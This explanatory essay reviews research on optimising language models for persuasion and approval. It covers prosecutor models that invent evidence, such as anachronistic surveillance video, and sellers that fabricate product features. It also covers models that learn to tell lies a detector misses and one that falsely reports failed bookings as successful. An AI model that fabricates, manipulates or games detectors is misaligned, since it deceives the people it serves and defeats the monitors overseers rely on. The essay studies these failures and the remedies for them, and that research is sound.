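In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, examined what a model learns when its reward depends only on changing someone's mind. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of the evidence. It makes three arguments to a juror, played by the larger model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which states a probability of guilt after each one. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. The reward was

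r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt and μ₃ the final one. With a stubborn juror who starts at 0.1, 100 training steps raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The maximum possible shift is 0.9.

The Qwen model that played the juror also checked each game for 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of which count as misaligned. Some of the misaligned ones distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence, and others put improper pressure on the juror. After training, prosecutors used over 25% more kinds of misaligned tactics per game, and invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model cited a pub's surveillance video, though surveillance video didn't exist at the time.

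Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true", so it had no reason to punish a fabrication. Neither did the readers in El and Zou's experiment, who never saw the news article. Adding a defense lawyer who could challenge invented evidence would show how much of the increase depends on the juror's trust in the prosecutor's evidence.

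### Which remedy did the work

Wei and colleagues first tried a prompt that defined all 42 tactics and prohibited the misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, the prompt reduced misaligned tactics by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on 614 clean example games raised these reductions to 19.2% and 27.2% when each model had written its own examples, and to 45.1% and 16.4% when GPT-5.4-mini had written them.

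These improvements faded once the models trained on belief change alone, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In one game, a model planned in its reasoning to use only legitimate tactics, then gave a letter a date that was not in the evidence. The effect of the harm reminder tested on Chirper.ai agents might fade in the same way if agents were also trained for engagement.

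The more durable remedy was to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic found in a game. A tactic then increases the reward only if it raises the juror's final probability of guilt by more than 0.3. The table shows the changes after 200 steps with both the penalty and the guidance prompt.

| Starting model | Misaligned tactics, 4B | Misaligned tactics, 8B | Shift in belief, 4B | Shift in belief, 8B |
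|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalty accounted for most of the improvement in conduct. The better starting model reduced misaligned tactics further and mainly made the larger model more persuasive, while examples the model had written itself added little. Every penalized run included the guidance prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well the penalty works without it.

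These gains in persuasiveness are also smaller than those from the belief-only reward. If the percentages are relative to the original models' 0.49 and 0.37, the best penalized versions reached about 0.64 and 0.55, compared with 0.86 for the belief-only reward. By that estimate, a company that adopted the penalty would give up between a quarter and just over a third of the persuasive effect it could have had.

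The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, which makes the result less reassuring. Some of the coercion was mild. For example, a prosecutor who says the evidence pushes the probability of guilt above 90% counts as coercing the juror, and a model can easily drop such a line. Distortion may have persisted partly because the penalty counts each tactic only once per game, so a second invented exhibit adds no further penalty. Penalizing every invented claim would close this gap, and the judge already counts them.

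The same Qwen model played the juror, set the penalties and scored the results, so the prosecutors could have learned wording that it fails to recognize as misaligned. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in a check of 30 games, where half of the sampled model versions were penalized ones. But they reviewed the model's answers instead of judging the games independently, which tends to raise agreement.

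Wei and colleagues also trained prosecutors to recognize fabricated claims. The prosecutors became nearly perfect at this but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Teaching a model to identify falsehoods evidently doesn't stop it from using them when they earn a reward.

### How large a penalty must be

A platform usually can't choose how other people train their agents, but it can penalize what the agents post. In the two-poster example, a penalty must exceed 5 units of attention to deter a sensational post. If the platform detects only half of sensational posts, the poster loses half the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed 10 units.

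False alarms raise the requirement further. Suppose the detector also flags 5% of plain posts. Turning sensational then raises the risk of a penalty from 5% to 50%, and deterrence requires

(0.50 − 0.05) × F > 5

so F must exceed 11.1. A plain post loses an average of 0.56 units, about 1% of the 50 it would otherwise receive. This cost falls unevenly, since 19 plain posts in 20 lose nothing and the other loses more than a fifth of its attention.

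Honest posters can also receive most of the penalties. If 20 posts in 1,000 are sensational, the detector flags 10 of them and 49 of the 980 plain ones, so 83% of penalties fall on plain posts. This share rises as deterrence succeeds, because there are fewer sensational posts to catch. If sensational posts take no more effort to write than plain ones, their advantage doubles to 10 units, and the penalty F must exceed 22.2 to deter them.

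### Reputation without knowing the truth

A platform can spare most honest posters by ignoring a small number of flags. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built this idea into a simulated marketplace in July 2026. Language models write product listings and sometimes claim features that the product lacks. The platform can't check these claims and sees only complaints, which come from misled buyers and occasionally from satisfied ones by mistake. Complaints lower a seller's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1, by

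P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, c the strength of the penalty and τ the rate that the platform forgives. Reputation recovers slowly between penalties, and a seller with a lower reputation attracts fewer buyers.

In the basic simulation, satisfied buyers complain 5% of the time and the platform penalizes only complaint rates above about 7.5%, so an honest seller normally avoids the penalty. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. Yang and colleagues include it because they assume buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less and therefore complain less when misled. The platform has to assume the size of this effect because it never learns which buyers were misled.

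Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% when the platform forgave no complaints and 91% under a strong flat penalty.

Forgiveness leaves room for some lying. If 55% of misled buyers complain, a seller that misleads 5% of its buyers has a complaint rate of

0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.075

which is just low enough to escape any penalty. When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the margin without telling them its size, the models overshot, fabricating 47% to 77% of the features they added. Their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, compared with 2.3% for a perfectly calculating cheat. The rule limits what a careful cheat can do, and a careless one can do more damage despite being punished.

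### Honesty instructions and the effect of a penalty

Telling sellers to be honest did little to stop them from fabricating information. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction on four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. When sellers were under pressure to win, fabrication rates ranged from 43% to 93% with an honesty instruction and from 82% to 99% without one. Warning that lies would damage the seller's reputation worked best, but only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

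The pressure came from instructions that contradicted the request for honesty. One told sellers that their "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and another told them to "Ignore generic disclaimers". The experiment therefore shows that sellers can follow a conflicting instruction over one to be honest, but not that competition alone would make them disregard the request for honesty.

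The reputation penalty by itself also barely changed what sellers wrote. Fabrication fell when a seller whose reputation had dropped received a note saying that its latest change was hurting it and should be reversed. When the note stayed in force after reputation recovered, fabrication was lower than among unpenalized sellers with a neutral note, by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 points in the two commercial models. When the note did not stay in force, sellers resumed fabricating whenever their reputations recovered.

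Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, not obedience, because sellers that could lie without a penalty kept lying. But those sellers never received the note telling sellers to reverse a change, so the comparison doesn't show whether the honest sellers obeyed the note or worked out that lying reduced their sales. Sending the note to sellers whose reputation had not fallen would help distinguish the two. The comparisons of how well different penalties protect buyers also used sellers that were given the note, so the protection could be weaker if real sellers don't get it.

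### Complaints on a social network

Complaints are a much poorer guide to harm on a social network than in a marketplace. A buyer learns whether a jacket is waterproof when it rains, but a reader may never learn that the death toll in a post was invented, and may like the post because of that figure. The people a hostile post harms may not read it, and readers can report an accurate post because they dislike it.

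The marketplace rule works only if misled people complain at a higher rate than the platform tolerates. Suppose the platform tolerates reports from 7.5% of readers, and 3% report an appealing falsehood while 10% report an accurate but unwelcome post. The platform would then punish only the accurate poster. A penalty based on downvotes would have had little effect on Moltbook, where agents almost never downvoted anything.

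Reputation also has to be hard to replace. Moltbook's owners averaged dozens of registered agents each, so an owner whose agent lost its reputation could often have switched to another. A seller with a warehouse and an established brand can't start again as easily.

### A feed tuned on simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg chose their six redesigns in advance. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, instead let software search for a good policy inside a simulation. The software recommends posts to simulated users, observes their reactions and learns which pairings of user and post earn the highest reward. To encourage contact between opposing sides, the reward for each pairing is

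r = ½ × |s₁ − s₂| × h × max(0, 1 − 4T)

where s₁ and s₂ are the opinions of the author and the reader on a scale from −1 to +1, h is a weight for the type of reaction, and T is the reaction's toxicity. If two complete opponents interact with h = 1 and a toxicity of 0.1, the reward is 0.6. At a toxicity of 0.25 it falls to zero. Interactions between users who fully agree also earn zero, whether they are friendly or abusive, so the reward gives the software no direct reason to prevent hostility within a camp.

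The simulated users, which ran on a small Qwen model fine-tuned on Twitter data, discussed anti-abortion legislation. With the tuned recommendations, the share of interactions between opposing sides rose from 4% to 56%, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In a separate test, a fifth of users began by posting a false claim, and the software adjusted how widely each user's posts could spread. The share of misinformation fell from 40% to 24%. A simpler learning method reduced it to 26%, so the choice of algorithm may matter little.

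The recommendations also moved the average opinion from 0.014 to 0.376, toward support for anti-abortion legislation, a side effect that Huang and colleagues don't discuss. The reward neither encouraged nor discouraged this shift. A platform that used such a policy to bring opponents together could unintentionally change its users' politics.

### Whether the tuned policy would work on people

Every outcome in PolicySim is simulated. The fine-tuned agents matched real users' choice of action 65.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the same model without fine-tuning. That test used the feeds people already had, so it doesn't show how they would react to many more posts from opponents. Optimization makes this limitation more serious because it favors whatever simulated users respond to, even when real people wouldn't respond the same way.

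Experiments on AI assistants offer some evidence about how well such training transfers. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained writing assistants with different kinds of simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1% of comparisons with the original assistant, while one trained with a model that merely played the role of a user won 50.6%, no better than chance. This supports Huang and colleagues' decision to fine-tune their agents on real posts, although helping someone write is very different from showing them political opponents.

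The first assistant's score had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in its own training environment, so the failure did not show there. When Suh and colleagues paired both assistants with the fine-tuned users, the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5. A platform could run the same inexpensive check by tuning a feed on one simulated population and testing it on another built differently.

Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found that the simulators gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction. If simulated opponents are similarly agreeable, a policy may show people far more opposing posts than they will discuss politely. Experiments that reranked real feeds moved feelings toward the other party by only about two degrees. A platform should therefore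 expect smaller effects than PolicySim's and test the policy on a small group of users first.

### Learning to satisfy the detector

The penalty calculation assumed that every sensational post has the same chance of being detected. An agent that learns from experience can look for the ones that escape. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a true answer and −1 to a detected lie. If a detector caught 57% of lies at random, lying would earn an average of

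0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29

and honesty would clearly pay better. Yet a model trained by reinforcement learning with a detector of about that accuracy lied in 93% of its answers, because it had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the figure was 8%.

Raising the share of lies caught from about 68% to 91% meant flagging 1% of honest answers instead of 0.1%. Keeping the model close to its original version during training also reduced lying.

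An agent can also replace a harm that the detector catches with one it misses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users and used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced harm in some settings. But in one where a booking tool kept failing, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of their trips. Models that had learned to manipulate users often scored no worse on standard toxicity tests.

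On a social network, a toxicity penalty could similarly push agents from insults toward polite insinuation or invented statistics. It could also produce useless text. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a model trained against a toxicity classifier without a fluency constraint settled on repetitive, fairly neutral words, partly because of a quirk in the classifier. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that is not used in training. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors would be well suited to using one.

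### Who has a reason to adopt safeguards

The account that posts a falsehood gets the extra likes, while its readers are harmed. A company that trains its agent with a misalignment penalty may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Williams and colleagues point out that training on users' approval is also commercially attractive because the feedback is free and satisfied users may use a product more.

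Posters may still support a rule that binds everyone, since both posters in the two-poster example do better if neither is sensational. But their only gain is the effort they save by not producing sensational content. Language models make that content easy to produce, so they may remove the posters' own reason to support the rule.

A platform can impose a rule on all its accounts, so its incentives matter most. It might lose little by doing so, since the alternative feeds tested by Stray and colleagues changed daily use by less than half a minute. But *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment, found that in the group whose feeds it altered, users who had been more active beforehand shared a higher proportion of toxic posts. A platform has the most to lose by annoying these users. Moltbook's operator could rewrite its agents' instructions, but had no obvious financial reason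 to do so for the benefit of people outside the network.

A regulator could give platforms a reason to reduce escalation by fining them according to how much harm a detector finds. Platforms would then have the same incentive as their agents to make the detector find less harm, so someone else would have to choose and run it.
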